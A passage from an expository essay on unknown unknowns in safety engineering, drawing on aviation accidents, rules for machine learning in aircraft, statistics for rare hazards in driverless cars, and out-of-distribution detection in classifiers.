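Downer's main example involves the fuselage of a Boeing aircraft. Boeing divided the aluminium skin into panels ten inches square, bounded by straps meant to redirect any crack so that a tear would open a small flap and release the cabin pressure safely. The design allowed for cracks up to 40 inches long, because engineers expected the worst damage to come from a broken engine blade. They drove two 15-inch blades through a pressurised section, and the skin flapped open as intended. They also pressurised half a fuselage 150,000 times, twice its planned life, without producing a major crack.

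The test fuselage was new, dry and properly glued. Aloha's aircraft was 19 years old and flew short trips in salty air, and the glue between its layers of skin had failed in places. Water got in and corroded the metal, which put extra stress on the rivets. Tiny cracks formed at neighbouring rivet holes and then suddenly joined into one too long for the straps to stop. Engineers knew about such cracks but believed they grew slowly enough for routine inspections to find them.

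Downer concludes that the Aloha accident was neither preventable nor foreseeable. The official findings support only part of that. The NTSB named the airline's failure to detect the damage as the probable cause. Downer attributes this finding to an American habit of assigning blame, and notes that Aloha said it had met every requirement and that it received few if any sanctions. But the NTSB also criticised the American regulator, the FAA, for not requiring airlines to inspect all the joints that Boeing wanted inspected. And one passenger had noticed a crack in the fuselage while boarding but told nobody.

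The weak glue was therefore a known known for Boeing and the FAA, and the visible crack was an unknown known. The way small cracks could suddenly join was an unknown unknown for nearly everyone, because they held a false belief about it. Downer is right about that mechanism, but a wider inspection order might have prevented the accident even if nobody had understood how the cracks joined.

### Qantas 72, 2008

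On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth twice pitched nose-down without a command from its pilots. More than 100 people were hurt, many thrown against the ceiling. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau traced the problem to one of three units that measure the aircraft's speed, altitude and angle to the airflow. The unit had started sending short bursts of false values, or spikes.

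Airbus had anticipated false values. The flight-control computers compared the three units and rejected any that disagreed with the others for more than a second. If a false value lasted less than that, the computers kept using the last good value for 1.2 seconds, then returned to the current reading. If a second spike arrived at exactly that moment, they used it as if it were correct. On this flight, the false reading showed the nose at a dangerously steep angle, and the computers pushed the nose down.

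The investigators knew of only three cases of this failure in the measuring units in over 128 million operating hours. It had upset an aircraft only once in 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340. Airbus knew that false data was a hazard but had not foreseen two spikes 1.2 seconds apart, which made this pattern an unknown unknown.

The same unit on the same aircraft had sent spikes in 2006, which Turner's supporters could cite as a warning. But that flight continued normally, so the event gave no sign that the timing of the spikes mattered, and the warning looks much clearer in hindsight. Engineers would have had a better chance of finding the gap with a broader search, such as simulating spikes of random length and spacing. This might have revealed the gap without any warning, so it was probably one of Ramasesh and Browning's "knowable" unknown unknowns.

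A later failure fits Downer's prediction that such failures recur until somebody understands them. In December 2008, a unit on another Qantas A330 failed in the same way. By then Airbus had told pilots how to respond. The crew switched the unit off, and the aircraft did not pitch down. Airbus later rewrote the software.

### The 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019

Two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months. *The Boeing 737 MAX Accidents* (Daniels, 2020) reports that the first crash, in Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killed 189 people, and the second, in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killed 157. In both crashes, a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high, and a program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. Each aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight.

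Boeing had rated an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two classes below "catastrophic". It assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and counteract it within a few seconds. Certification rules do not allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe, so with a higher rating Boeing could hardly have justified relying on one sensor.

A committee of the US House of Representatives found that people at Boeing had reason to doubt both assumptions. In a simulator session in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and described the result as catastrophic. In 2015, a Boeing engineer asked in an email whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Boeing later allowed MCAS to move the tail much further. The committee found no evidence that the employees who knew of the slow response had told the FAA about it, though some of them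 had been authorised to act for the agency.

Before the first crash, the hazard was therefore an unknown known for Boeing as a company and for the FAA. Pilots knew less, because their manuals did not describe MCAS. The aircraft that crashed in Indonesia had the same fault on its previous flight, and that crew regained control by switching off the electric motor that moves the tail. Their report left this out, so the next crew did not learn of it.

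By the second crash, the danger was a known known, at least in outline. Boeing and the FAA had warned pilots about it, and the FAA had estimated in December 2018 that the fleet might suffer 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, apparently because it still expected pilots to respond correctly.

These warnings concerned specific problems. A ten-second response contradicted a figure in the safety assessment, and the question about one sensor directly addressed the weakness. Downer does not count this case as an example of his theory. In an essay on a more recent Boeing failure, *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, he describes the MAX disasters as "rooted in avoidable design shortcomings".

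### The Airbus A320 recall, 2025

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched down without a command from its pilots. The pilots diverted to Tampa, where at least 15 people went to hospital. On 28 November, Airbus announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data the flight controls need, and that about 6,000 aircraft needed a fix. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) made the fix compulsory the same day. On most aircraft, engineers reinstalled the previous software version, which took a few hours.

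Engineers have known for decades that radiation from space can change data in a computer's memory. The Australian investigators considered this as a possible trigger for the fault in the Qantas 72 unit but reached no conclusion. The remedy suggests that the newer software coped with corrupted data less well than the older version. Airbus therefore knew about the hazard of radiation, but the weakness in its update was probably an unknown unknown.

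That classification is provisional because it relies mainly on Airbus's diagnosis. Some physicists doubted that the Sun was responsible, since it was not especially active that day. They suspected a cosmic ray from elsewhere. If investigators found that a test had already revealed the weakness, the weakness would count as an unknown known.

### What somebody knew and what nobody knew

| Case | Known to somebody beforehand | Apparently known to nobody |
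|---|---|---|
| Aloha 243 | Early 737s had badly glued joints. | Small cracks could suddenly join and defeat the straps. |
| Qantas 72 | Sensor units could send false values. | Two spikes 1.2 seconds apart would get past the filter. |
| 737 MAX | MCAS used one sensor, and a test pilot had reacted too slowly. | Nothing essential |
| A320 recall | Radiation could corrupt data. | The new software coped with it less well. |

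The two schools disagree partly because they answer different questions. Downer asks whether engineers could have known how the machine would fail. In three of the four cases they apparently did not know, and his theory explains why their tests had not revealed it. Turner and Paté-Cornell ask whether somebody had enough information to prevent the disaster. Somebody clearly did in the MAX case, and probably did in the Aloha case. It is much less clear for Qantas 72, and too early to say for the A320.

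People can also misuse each theory in a different way. A manufacturer can call its own negligence an epistemic accident, and an inquiry can treat almost any old email as a warning. A fair test of either claim would be to count the equally serious concerns in the company's records as they stood the day before the accident. Inquiries usually work backwards from the accident, so they find the one email that proved right without counting the hundreds that did not.

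### Why airliners are so reliable anyway

Airliners crash far less often than one would expect if tests can share the engineers' mistakes. Nobody can test a new aircraft for the billion flight hours needed to show that it meets the limit on catastrophic failures. Engineers instead calculate its reliability from test results for duplicated parts, assuming that the parts fail independently. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) argues that these calculations therefore predict imperfectly. In June 1982, for example, volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a British Airways 747 at once.

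Even so, service records show that most airliners are about as reliable as the calculations promised. Downer, in *Rational Accidents*, a book published in 2023, takes up this puzzle, and his 2017 article gives the solution in compact form. Regulators say that they predict reliability from tests and models, but in practice they rely mostly on the record of earlier aircraft. Three habits make that possible:

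- Manufacturers change designs slowly. Electronic flight controls and composite materials both promised to save fuel, but manufacturers waited until air forces had used them for decades.
- Airlines fly large numbers of similar aircraft for many hours a day, which brings out rare failures that no laboratory would reproduce.
- Investigators study accidents and near misses thoroughly, sometimes searching the ocean floor for years, and manufacturers build the lessons into later designs.

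The habits depend on one another. A lesson about how one type of joint cracks is useful only while aircraft still have that joint, so changing the design makes some of the lessons from earlier accidents obsolete.

Downer's counterexample is Concorde, which had a new wing shape, new materials and more than twice the speed of other airliners. Its only fatal crash, in 2000, came after only about 50,000 flights, which he takes as evidence that it was much less reliable than ordinary jets. But one crash is weak evidence, because even an aircraft that crashes once in a million flights has about a 5% chance of crashing within its first 50,000. Warnings of the kind Turner describes also preceded the accident. Concorde tyres had burst dozens of times before, and debris had sometimes pierced the fuel tanks.

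The MAX raises a more serious difficulty. It was the latest version of a 1960s aircraft, the sort of gradual change that Downer credits for aviation's safety, but an aircraft can have unfamiliar software even when its airframe has changed little. Downer acknowledges that regulators can never perfectly define a "light modification", so the system depends on companies judging honestly how much they have changed a design. He thinks changes in Boeing's culture have made the company worse at this.

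### Systems that are new or often updated

Downer argues that aviation's success does not carry over even to nuclear reactors, because there are too few of them and their designs vary too much. Anyone who wants to make a fundamentally different machine equally reliable would have to start learning almost from the beginning.

Driverless cars have one advantage over reactors: a large fleet gains experience quickly. But frequent updates reduce the value of that experience. If 1,000 cars each drive ten hours a day and receive new software every six weeks, each version accumulates 420,000 hours before the next replaces it. Most of the earlier record still applies after a small, isolated change. But retraining a neural network may change its behaviour in situations where the engineers intended no change, so it is hard to say how much of the record still applies. The A320 recall shows that an ordinary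 update can introduce a weakness even in a conservative industry, and that keeping the previous version available is valuable.

### European rules for machine learning in aircraft

Aviation regulators now have to decide how much of this caution to apply to functions that a computer has learned from data. Existing methods do not fit these functions well. Software engineers normally trace each line of code to a written requirement and check that their tests run every part of the program. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that the numbers inside a neural network do not correspond to requirements, and that a single test can run the whole network without showing much about its behaviour.

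EASA is writing general guidance before approving many applications. Its central idea is "learning assurance", meaning evidence that the developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the result works well enough on new data. The guidance that Bezzecchi and colleagues describe would at first allow only systems that had finished learning before entering service. It also excluded machine learning from components at the two highest design assurance levels. Both limits resemble Downer's first habit, since they keep new technology away from the most dangerous functions until engineers have more experience with it.

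The guidance is now expanding to cover more autonomous systems. EASA (2026) released a third version of its concept paper in June and took comments until 12 August. The new version covers reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, and "advanced automation", in which a human may supervise remotely or not at all. EASA (2026) still labelled it a proposal when describing its plans to Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September.

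Binding rules are also unfinished. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications that respond to the EU AI Act. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply the general framework to the separate areas of aviation. The agency was still working on that step in September 2026, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

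The European approach to inputs outside the design domain is to define the domain carefully and then monitor whether the system stays within it. Applicants must state the conditions in which the system is meant to work and show that their data represent them. According to Torens and Gupta (2025), of the German Aerospace Center, the guidance also requires monitoring the surrounding conditions during operation and checking whether they match the training data. A monitor might track altitude, lighting, snow and fog. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that EASA does not specify the tools or processes, so how to build the monitor is largely up to the applicant.

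### The American roadmap and the joint standard

The FAA has started from individual projects. Its 2024 roadmap is a strategy that the agency intends to revise with experience, not certification rules. It recommends using existing methods where they work and starting with less critical functions. It also separates "learned" systems, which stay fixed after training, from "learning" systems, which keep changing in use, and limits the first approvals to learned ones. A fixed system is easier to test, and its service record stays relevant for longer.

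Bezzecchi and colleagues describe an early case, a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that suggests a cruising altitude to the pilot. Collins chose a function at the second-lowest assurance level, where a bad suggestion would do little harm. The FAA and Collins then agreed on what evidence certification would require. Collins had to describe the conditions in which the network was designed to operate, but under the roadmap's case-by-case approach, the response to unfamiliar inputs is decided separately for each project. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, a final report published in June 2026 on American research that ended in 2024, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

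Industry hopes to bring the two approaches closer through a joint standard, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. In 2019, the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International set up a joint committee to write it. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025, when SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. That date passed, and EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed the standard as under development. The working group's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, gives new targets of 31 December 2026 for the standard and mid-2027 for supporting guidance and an analysis of reinforcement learning.

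The standard's requirements for inputs outside the design domain will not be settled until the final text appears. Requiring systems to monitor the domain would catch many known unknowns, such as snow reaching a system trained only in clear weather. It would help less with the kind of mistake Downer describes, because engineers choose which conditions to monitor using the same beliefs that shaped the design. In 1988, a monitor that counted pressurisation cycles but ignored salt and failing glue would not have flagged Aloha's aircraft as unusual.

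## Whether unknown hazards can be counted

A company cannot list the hazards nobody has thought of, but it might still estimate how often one will turn up. Some economic theorists argue that the usual models of uncertainty cannot represent such a hazard. Statisticians can put a limit on the rate of all surprises together and estimate what share of them will be new. Both can be right, because the theorists' proof is about a particular hazard rather than the total.

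### A proof that nobody is unaware of anything

Economists often describe uncertainty with a set of states, written Ω, that covers every way the world could be. An event *E* is the set of states in which some statement is true, such as "a stripe of sunlight lies across the lane". *K*(*E*) is the set of states in which a person knows that *E* is true. *U*(*E*) is the set in which the person is unaware of *E*, meaning that the possibility has never occurred to them. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, set three conditions on unawareness (¬ means "not"):

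- Someone who is unaware of *E* does not know *E*, and does not know that they do not know it: *U*(*E*) ⊆ ¬*K*(*E*) ∩ ¬*K*(¬*K*(*E*)).
- Someone who is unaware of *E* is also unaware of being unaware of it: *U*(*E*) ⊆ *U*(*U*(*E*)).
- Nobody ever knows that they are unaware of *E* in particular: *K*(*U*(*E*)) = ∅.

All three seem reasonable. In one of the paper's examples, a man has a house built and does not foresee that city regulations will forbid the driveway he wants. He does not know about the regulations, and it would be absurd to say that he knows he does not know about them.

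The proof takes one line. *U*(*E*) is itself an event, so the first condition applies to it as well. By the third condition, *K*(*U*(*E*)) is empty, so its opposite is the whole of Ω. Therefore:

*U*(*E*) ⊆ *U*(*U*(*E*)) ⊆ ¬*K*(¬*K*(*U*(*E*))) = ¬*K*(Ω)

Ω is true whatever happens, so knowing Ω means knowing a tautology, such as "it will rain or it will not". The usual models assume that people know all tautologies, so ¬*K*(Ω) is empty. *U*(*E*) must then be empty too, which means that nobody in these models is unaware of anything.

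Weaker assumptions about logic do not help much. If people need not know every tautology but do know whatever follows from what they know, then anyone who is unaware of one thing knows nothing. If they know only the obvious truths about things they are aware of, then anyone who is unaware of one thing is unaware of everything.

Dekel and colleagues attribute the problem to the set of states, which has to be both the analyst's list of possibilities and that of the person being modeled. An analyst who includes reflected sunlight in the model therefore also puts it on the engineers' list. The "unknown" state in Gansch and Adee's network has the same problem, because engineers who add such a state are aware of it.

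### Replies to the proof

*Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004) replaces the single set of states with several, some described in a richer vocabulary than others. In the port city, the vocabulary of one set might cover only fog and trams, while that of a richer set also covers reflections. The engineers reason within the poorer set, where they know every tautology they can express but cannot express anything about reflections. This model allows real unawareness and keeps the reasonable conditions. But only someone who has already thought of reflections can write down the richer set, so the model suits an accident inquiry better than a company looking for hazards it has overlooked.

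*Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* (2016) disputes the proof's significance. It separates three notions of awareness and argues that the standard models may fail for one of them but can handle the other two.

The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø asked how people should revise their beliefs when they discover a new possibility. Their 2013 rule keeps the ratios between the probabilities of the old possibilities the same. Suppose the taxi company attributes 60% of its unexplained stops to fog and 40% to trams, and then discovers the stripe of sunlight. If it now attributes 10% to the stripe, it should attribute 54% to fog and 36% to trams, so that the ratio is still three to two. The rule does not determine the 10%, and keeping the ratio would be a mistake if the company had been blaming fog for stops that the stripe caused.

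Dekel and colleagues, like Smithson, accept that people can know they are unaware of something without being able to name it. For example, engineers can understand the statement "Something we have not thought of will stop a taxi this month", give it a probability and check it against the month's records.

### The rule of three

Suppose a fleet drives *n* miles without an accident. If the true chance of an accident is *p* per mile, the chance of driving that far without one is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which is very close to *e*<sup>−*pn*</sup>. When *pn* equals 3, this is about 5%. At any accident rate above 3/*n*, the fleet would have avoided an accident less than 5% of the time, so 3/*n* is an upper limit on the rate with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

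The port city's twenty taxis together drive 4,000 km a day. After 150 days without an injury, the company could claim an injury rate of at most one per 200,000 km. This limit covers every cause of injury, including those nobody has thought of, provided that the next 150 days resemble the last.

Americans suffered 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, calculates that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars running day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. The car industry sometimes accepts 50% confidence for components, which would reduce the distance to about 64 million miles.

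A fleet that does have fatal crashes must drive much farther before researchers can estimate its death rate. Kalra and Paddock calculate that an estimate to within 20% would require 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Injuries are far more common, so about 4 million injury-free miles would be enough to show that a fleet matches the human rate of reported injuries.

According to CleanTechnica's *Why Autonomous Vehicles Need Billions of Miles* (2025), Waymo had driven roughly 100 million miles without a human driver by December 2025. Even if nobody had died in a crash over that distance, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 3 deaths per 100 million miles, nearly three times the American average. Deaths are too rare for this distance to show whether the cars are more or less deadly than average.

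In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), a mailing-list post, Jones objects that a fleet size of 100 cars is arbitrary. He calculates that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover 275 million miles in 110 days and 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. But those cars would already be on public roads, whereas Kalra and Paddock were asking whether a company could prove its cars safe before selling them.

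### Surprises seen only once

Unlike the rule of three, Good-Turing estimation can separate new hazards from familiar ones, using a careful log of past surprises. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the method while breaking German codes in the Second World War. Suppose the taxi company has logged 400 surprises and sorted them into kinds, and 60 of them are the only ones of their kind. A surprise taken at random from the log and treated as the next to arrive would be of a new kind only if it were one of those 60. The method therefore estimates that the next surprise has about a 60 in 400, or 15%, chance of being of a new kind.

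If the taxis meet a surprise once per 100,000 miles, they will meet a new kind about once per 670,000 miles. The company could then estimate how often its taxis meet something from area 3 of ISO 21448, even though it could not name an example. It could also use that estimate to set the share of "unknown" objects in a network like Gansch and Adee's.

The method works only if the company keeps logging hazards that its taxis can now handle. Suppose it corrects the software as soon as a stripe of sunlight confuses a taxi, then stops logging stripes because they no longer cause trouble. If it treats every hazard this way, each will appear in the log only once, and the estimate will stay at 100% however many hazards the company has dealt with.

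### The heavy tail

Knowing how often new kinds of hazard appear does not lower that rate. In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a talk at a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) argues that testing may hardly lower it either if there are very many rare kinds. He imagines two cars that each meet an unsafe surprise once per million miles, and tests each for a billion miles. The first car's surprises are of 100 equally common kinds, so the engineers see each kind about ten times and can correct them all. The second car's are of 100,000 kinds, so the engineers see only 1% of them, and after they correct those, the car still meets a surprise every 1.01 million miles.

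The difference is just as large when surprises occur once per 100,000 miles, all kinds are equally likely, and the engineers fix each kind the first time they see it.

| | Ten kinds | 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Each kind turns up once in | 1 million miles | 10 billion miles |
| Distance needed to halve the rate | 0.7 million miles | 6.9 billion miles |
| After 100 million miles | All ten corrected | About 1,000 corrected, and the rate about 1% lower |

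With ten kinds of hazard, the cars encounter every kind after an average of 10 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10), or about 29, encounters, which takes 2.9 million miles. Only ten of these encounters are surprises, because the corrected software handles the other 19.

Real roads probably produce a few common kinds of surprise and a long tail of rare ones. Suppose half of all surprises come from ten common kinds and half from 100,000 rare ones. After 10 million miles, the engineers will have corrected nearly all the common kinds, and the rate of surprises will have halved. The next 100 million miles will lower it by only about another half a percent. A manager who extrapolated from the early trend would greatly overestimate the later improvement.

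Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) similarly warn in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* that software reliability growth models, which extend such trends into the future, can occasionally be seriously wrong even about a system they usually predict well.

It is uncertain whether driving has such a tail, and Koopman's slide puts a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution". The best evidence comes from ordinary software. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60% of the faults each caused a failure on average only once in 5,000 years of operation. For driving, *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that one simple formula describes rare behaviour by both human drivers and automated cars. However, the study was about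 how vehicles move, not how many kinds of surprise there are.

The Good-Turing estimate could help settle this. If there are 100,000 equally likely kinds, a log of 1,000 encounters will contain about 990 whose kind appears only once, so the estimate gives the next encounter a 99% chance of being a new kind. If there are ten kinds, the estimate will be practically zero. The heavy tail is therefore a poor argument against counting surprises, but a much better one against what *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) calls a "drive/fail/fix" process, in which a company relies on correcting each problem after it appears.

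The table also optimistically assumes that every correction works. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, cites a school district's failed attempt to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. He thinks companies will never catch every rare case, and that the useful question is whether they can catch enough for people to accept the remaining risk. He expects that to take at least a decade, if it is possible at all.

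### Starting from the worst reasonable belief

The rule of three does not account for anything the engineers knew before testing. Bayesian methods include that knowledge as a prior, a set of probabilities assigned before the test. But few engineers could justify an exact probability for every possible failure rate. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only one or two statements they can defend, then uses the least favourable prior consistent with them.

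Suppose the engineers are 80% sure that their car fails in at most 1 in 10,000 traffic scenarios, and want to claim a rate of at most 1 in 1,000. The least favourable prior puts the 80% at exactly 1 in 10,000 and the other 20% just above 1 in 1,000, where an unacceptable car is hardest to distinguish from a good one. After *n* scenarios without a failure, their confidence in the claim is at least:

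*C* = 0.8(1 − 10<sup>−4</sup>)<sup>*n*</sup> / [0.8(1 − 10<sup>−4</sup>)<sup>*n*</sup> + 0.2(1 − 10<sup>−3</sup>)<sup>*n*</sup>]

This reaches 95% after about 1,730 scenarios, compared with 3,000 under the rule of three. If the engineers were only 50% sure at the start, they would need about 3,270. Lorenzo Strigini, a reliability researcher whom Jones quotes, says that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on the confidence people can justify beforehand. The method shows this dependence, but the evidence for the 80% has to come from elsewhere.

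In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) extend the method to cars that move to new conditions, such as a car that has driven safely through a winter and now has to drive in summer. They keep the 80% belief for each season and add 90% confidence that summer is no riskier, because difficult scenarios make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving. In their example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios count as about 120 summer ones. This is a sensible compromise between reusing the whole record and discarding it.

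However, the published confidence figures look too high. With no winter evidence and 200 failure-free summer scenarios, the formula above gives 82.7%, but the article reports a minimum of 84.4%. A prior that also satisfies the belief about the seasons can produce the lower value, so 84.4% is not the minimum. The figure of 120 needs checking too.

Missing detail can also make a cautious calculation too optimistic. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a safety monitor that can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. A coarse log may record only that the monitor failed. The missing detail makes no difference until the monitor fails. After one failure, an assessor with the coarse log may conclude that a modest amount of further failure-free operation will restore 95% confidence,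 while an assessor who separates the two types of failure may need about a thousand times as much.

In one version of the calculation, no amount is enough if the assessor's evidence allows that one type of failure never occurs. A single failure of that type disproves the most favourable explanation of the clean record and makes luck much more plausible. Salako and Muhammad suggest calculating the confidence for every way the recorded failures could divide between the two types, and using the lowest result.

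They also tested the assumption that each decision is independent of the one before. When the assessor doubts this, the guaranteed confidence rises at first as failure-free operation accumulates but eventually falls back towards zero, because a very long run without failures may only show that conditions stayed easy.

### What scenario coverage can add

Many companies prefer to test a catalogue of difficult scenarios instead of waiting for them to occur on the road. They then report coverage, the share of the catalogue they have tested. Zhao and colleagues point out that even 100% coverage leaves the remaining risk unknown, because it shows which situations the company has tried but not how often the car will fail. A company can also raise its coverage just by using broader categories, such as wider speed bands.

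To turn coverage into an estimate of risk, engineers have to weight each scenario by how often it occurs on the road. Zhao and colleagues define the result as the probability of failure in a randomly selected scenario. They argue that neither catalogue testing nor ordinary driving is always better. Catalogue testing may find more faults, but if each of these causes trouble only once every 5,000 years, correcting them will do less good than correcting a few that cause trouble every five years.

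The scenarios missing from the catalogue then set a limit of their own. If a share *m* of driving falls outside the catalogue, and the car fails in at most a share *b* of the scenarios inside it, the total failure rate is at most:

(1 − *m*) × *b* + *m*

This limit assumes the worst case, that the car fails every time it meets something unlisted. With *m* at 1 in 1,000 and *b* at 1 in 10,000, the limit is about 1.1 in 1,000. Testing the catalogue ten times as thoroughly would lower it only to about 1.01 in 1,000. To lower it much further, the company has to find more of the missing scenarios or show that the car usually copes with unfamiliar ones.

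### Severity, change and the choice of kinds

All these estimates depend on what the company counts. If a scraped mirror and a death each count as one entry in the log, surprises can become rarer overall while the dangerous ones become more common. Salako and Muhammad acknowledge that their model does not distinguish degrees of severity or include near misses, and that they have not linked the monitor's errors to risk per mile. Counting only deaths avoids mixing trivial and serious events, but it requires driving the enormous distances that Kalra and Paddock calculated.

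A total can also leave out who gets hurt. Koopman and Widen argue that a lower overall accident rate is not enough if autonomous cars shift risk onto vulnerable people.

In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), Koopman warns that earlier experience may be invalidated by any change in the surroundings or any software update, and updates may come every week. Between updates, a fleet of 1,000 cars might drive for 420,000 hours, or 10.5 million miles at 25 mph. If nobody dies in that time, the record of that version alone can only show that its death rate is below about 29 per 100 million miles, or 26 times the American average.

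Another weakness of the Good-Turing estimate is that it depends on someone's judgement of which surprises are of the same kind. The estimate is 100% if the taxi company describes its 400 surprises so precisely that no two match, and zero if it files them all under "the taxi was confused". A practical rule is to treat two surprises as one kind if the same correction would deal with both. For example, the white lorry against the low sun and the polished milk tanker that mirrors the sky would be one kind if letting the radar trigger the brakes solved both.

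Similar scenes can require different responses. Koopman gives the example of a person with a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross and drive on. If the person is a construction worker holding the sign, the car has to wait until the worker turns it round. Someone classifying scenes might easily put both under "pedestrian at stop sign", although the correct response to one would be dangerous in the other.

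## Whether a machine can recognise what it does not know

A log of surprises helps a company only after its cars have encountered them. Engineers would also like the car to detect a surprise as it happens. If an onboard monitor flags a kangaroo as unlike anything in the training images, the kangaroo changes from an unknown unknown to a known unknown for the car. The car can then slow down, stop or call for help, even though nobody trained it to recognise kangaroos. Researchers call this kind of flagging out-of-distribution detection, because the unfamiliar input is outside the distribution, or range of examples, used to train the system.

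### Unsure between labels, or outside all of them

The cheapest monitor uses the classifier's own confidence. A network that sorts objects into pedestrians and cars first computes a score for each label, *z*<sub>p</sub> and *z*<sub>c</sub>, and then converts the scores into probabilities:

*P*(pedestrian) = *e*<sup>*z*<sub>p</sub></sup> / (*e*<sup>*z*<sub>p</sub></sup> + *e*<sup>*z*<sub>c</sub></sup>)

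A clear image of a pedestrian might score 6 for "pedestrian" and 1 for "car", which gives a confidence of 99.3%. A blurred image might score 3 for both, which gives 50%, and the monitor would flag it. An image of a kangaroo might score −1 for "pedestrian" and −6 for "car". Both scores are low, but the difference between them is still 5, so the formula again gives 99.3% and the monitor would not flag the image.

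Confidence therefore measures how clearly one known label beats the others, not whether any of them fits. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that most monitors conflate the two. Its example is a classifier trained only to tell cats from dogs. The classifier may confidently label an airplane a cat or a dog if the airplane has a feature that separates cats from dogs, because its training did not require it to learn the other features that distinguish animals from airplanes.

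A monitor can use the highest raw score instead, which would separate the pedestrian's 6 from the kangaroo's −1. But training does not ensure that unfamiliar objects score low. Li and colleagues tested 14 image classifiers with several such measures, setting the threshold so that the monitor accepted 95% of familiar images. On average, it also accepted over 60% of unfamiliar ones. The opposite error occurred with familiar photographs that showed several objects. The classifiers' outputs did not clearly favour one label, so the monitor could barely distinguish these photographs from unfamiliar ones.

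The images came from general collections of objects and textures, so the 60% does not show how often a car would miss a strange object on the road. Tests on road scenes usually score individual pixels, and it is also hard to tell from those scores how a car would drive. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of a two-million-pixel frame, that is 20,000 pixels, and whether the car would brake depends on where they are.

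### Early searches for confident errors

Researchers were looking for confident errors well before this dispute. *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) used "known unknowns" for the mistakes a classifier makes when it is unsure, and "unknown unknowns" for those it makes when it is confident. The researchers paid people to find mistakes in two programs that classified web pages, one for hate speech and one for adult content.

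Ordinary inspection finds very few of the serious mistakes. Fewer than one web page in 1,000 contains hate speech. Suppose a program correctly classifies 95% of hateful pages and 95% of harmless ones. An inspector then has to read about 20,000 pages to find one hateful page that the program passed as harmless, and will also find about 1,000 harmless pages that it wrongly flagged.

Workers earned one cent for every five web addresses they submitted and up to 50 cents for each one that fooled the program. The bonus rose with the program's confidence in its wrong answer. An early version of the task went wrong because workers submitted harmless pages that the program had flagged, which were much easier to find than harmful pages it had missed. The researchers then created a separate task for each kind of error.

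For hate speech, 27% of the workers' submissions exposed an error, compared with 9% of pages in a standard check that sampled every level of confidence equally. For adult content, the figures were just over 25% and 16%. These rates overstate the workers' success because they exclude pages the workers tried but chose not to submit after seeing the program's answer. More usefully, the program had been 100% confident that the page was harmless in a quarter of the errors the workers found.

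Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016) automated part of the search in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*. They trained classifiers on black dogs and on cats of other colours, so that a white dog would look like a cat to the classifier. They then collected the test images that a classifier had labelled "cat" with more than 65% confidence and grouped similar ones together. An algorithm repeatedly picked a group, drew an image from it and obtained the true label, until it had checked 20% of the images. It returned more often to groups that had produced errors but still tried the others.

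The algorithm soon concentrated on groups such as white chihuahuas and brown dogs, and used few of its limited checks on white cats. It outperformed two obvious alternatives, checking the images the classifier was least confident about and checking those least like the training images. Lakkaraju and colleagues obtained similar results with three collections of text.

The experiment suited the method because the researchers had created the gap in the training data themselves, so the errors came in clusters. A one-off error would be no easier to find this way than by chance. A threshold of 65% is also low when there are only two labels, so some of these "unknown unknowns" were errors the classifier had been fairly unsure about. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* later combined the two strategies by summarising a model's confident decisions as readable rules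 and giving the rules to crowd workers as challenges.

All three methods need someone who can supply the right answer, so they can improve a car's training before its next release but cannot warn the car about the object in front of it.

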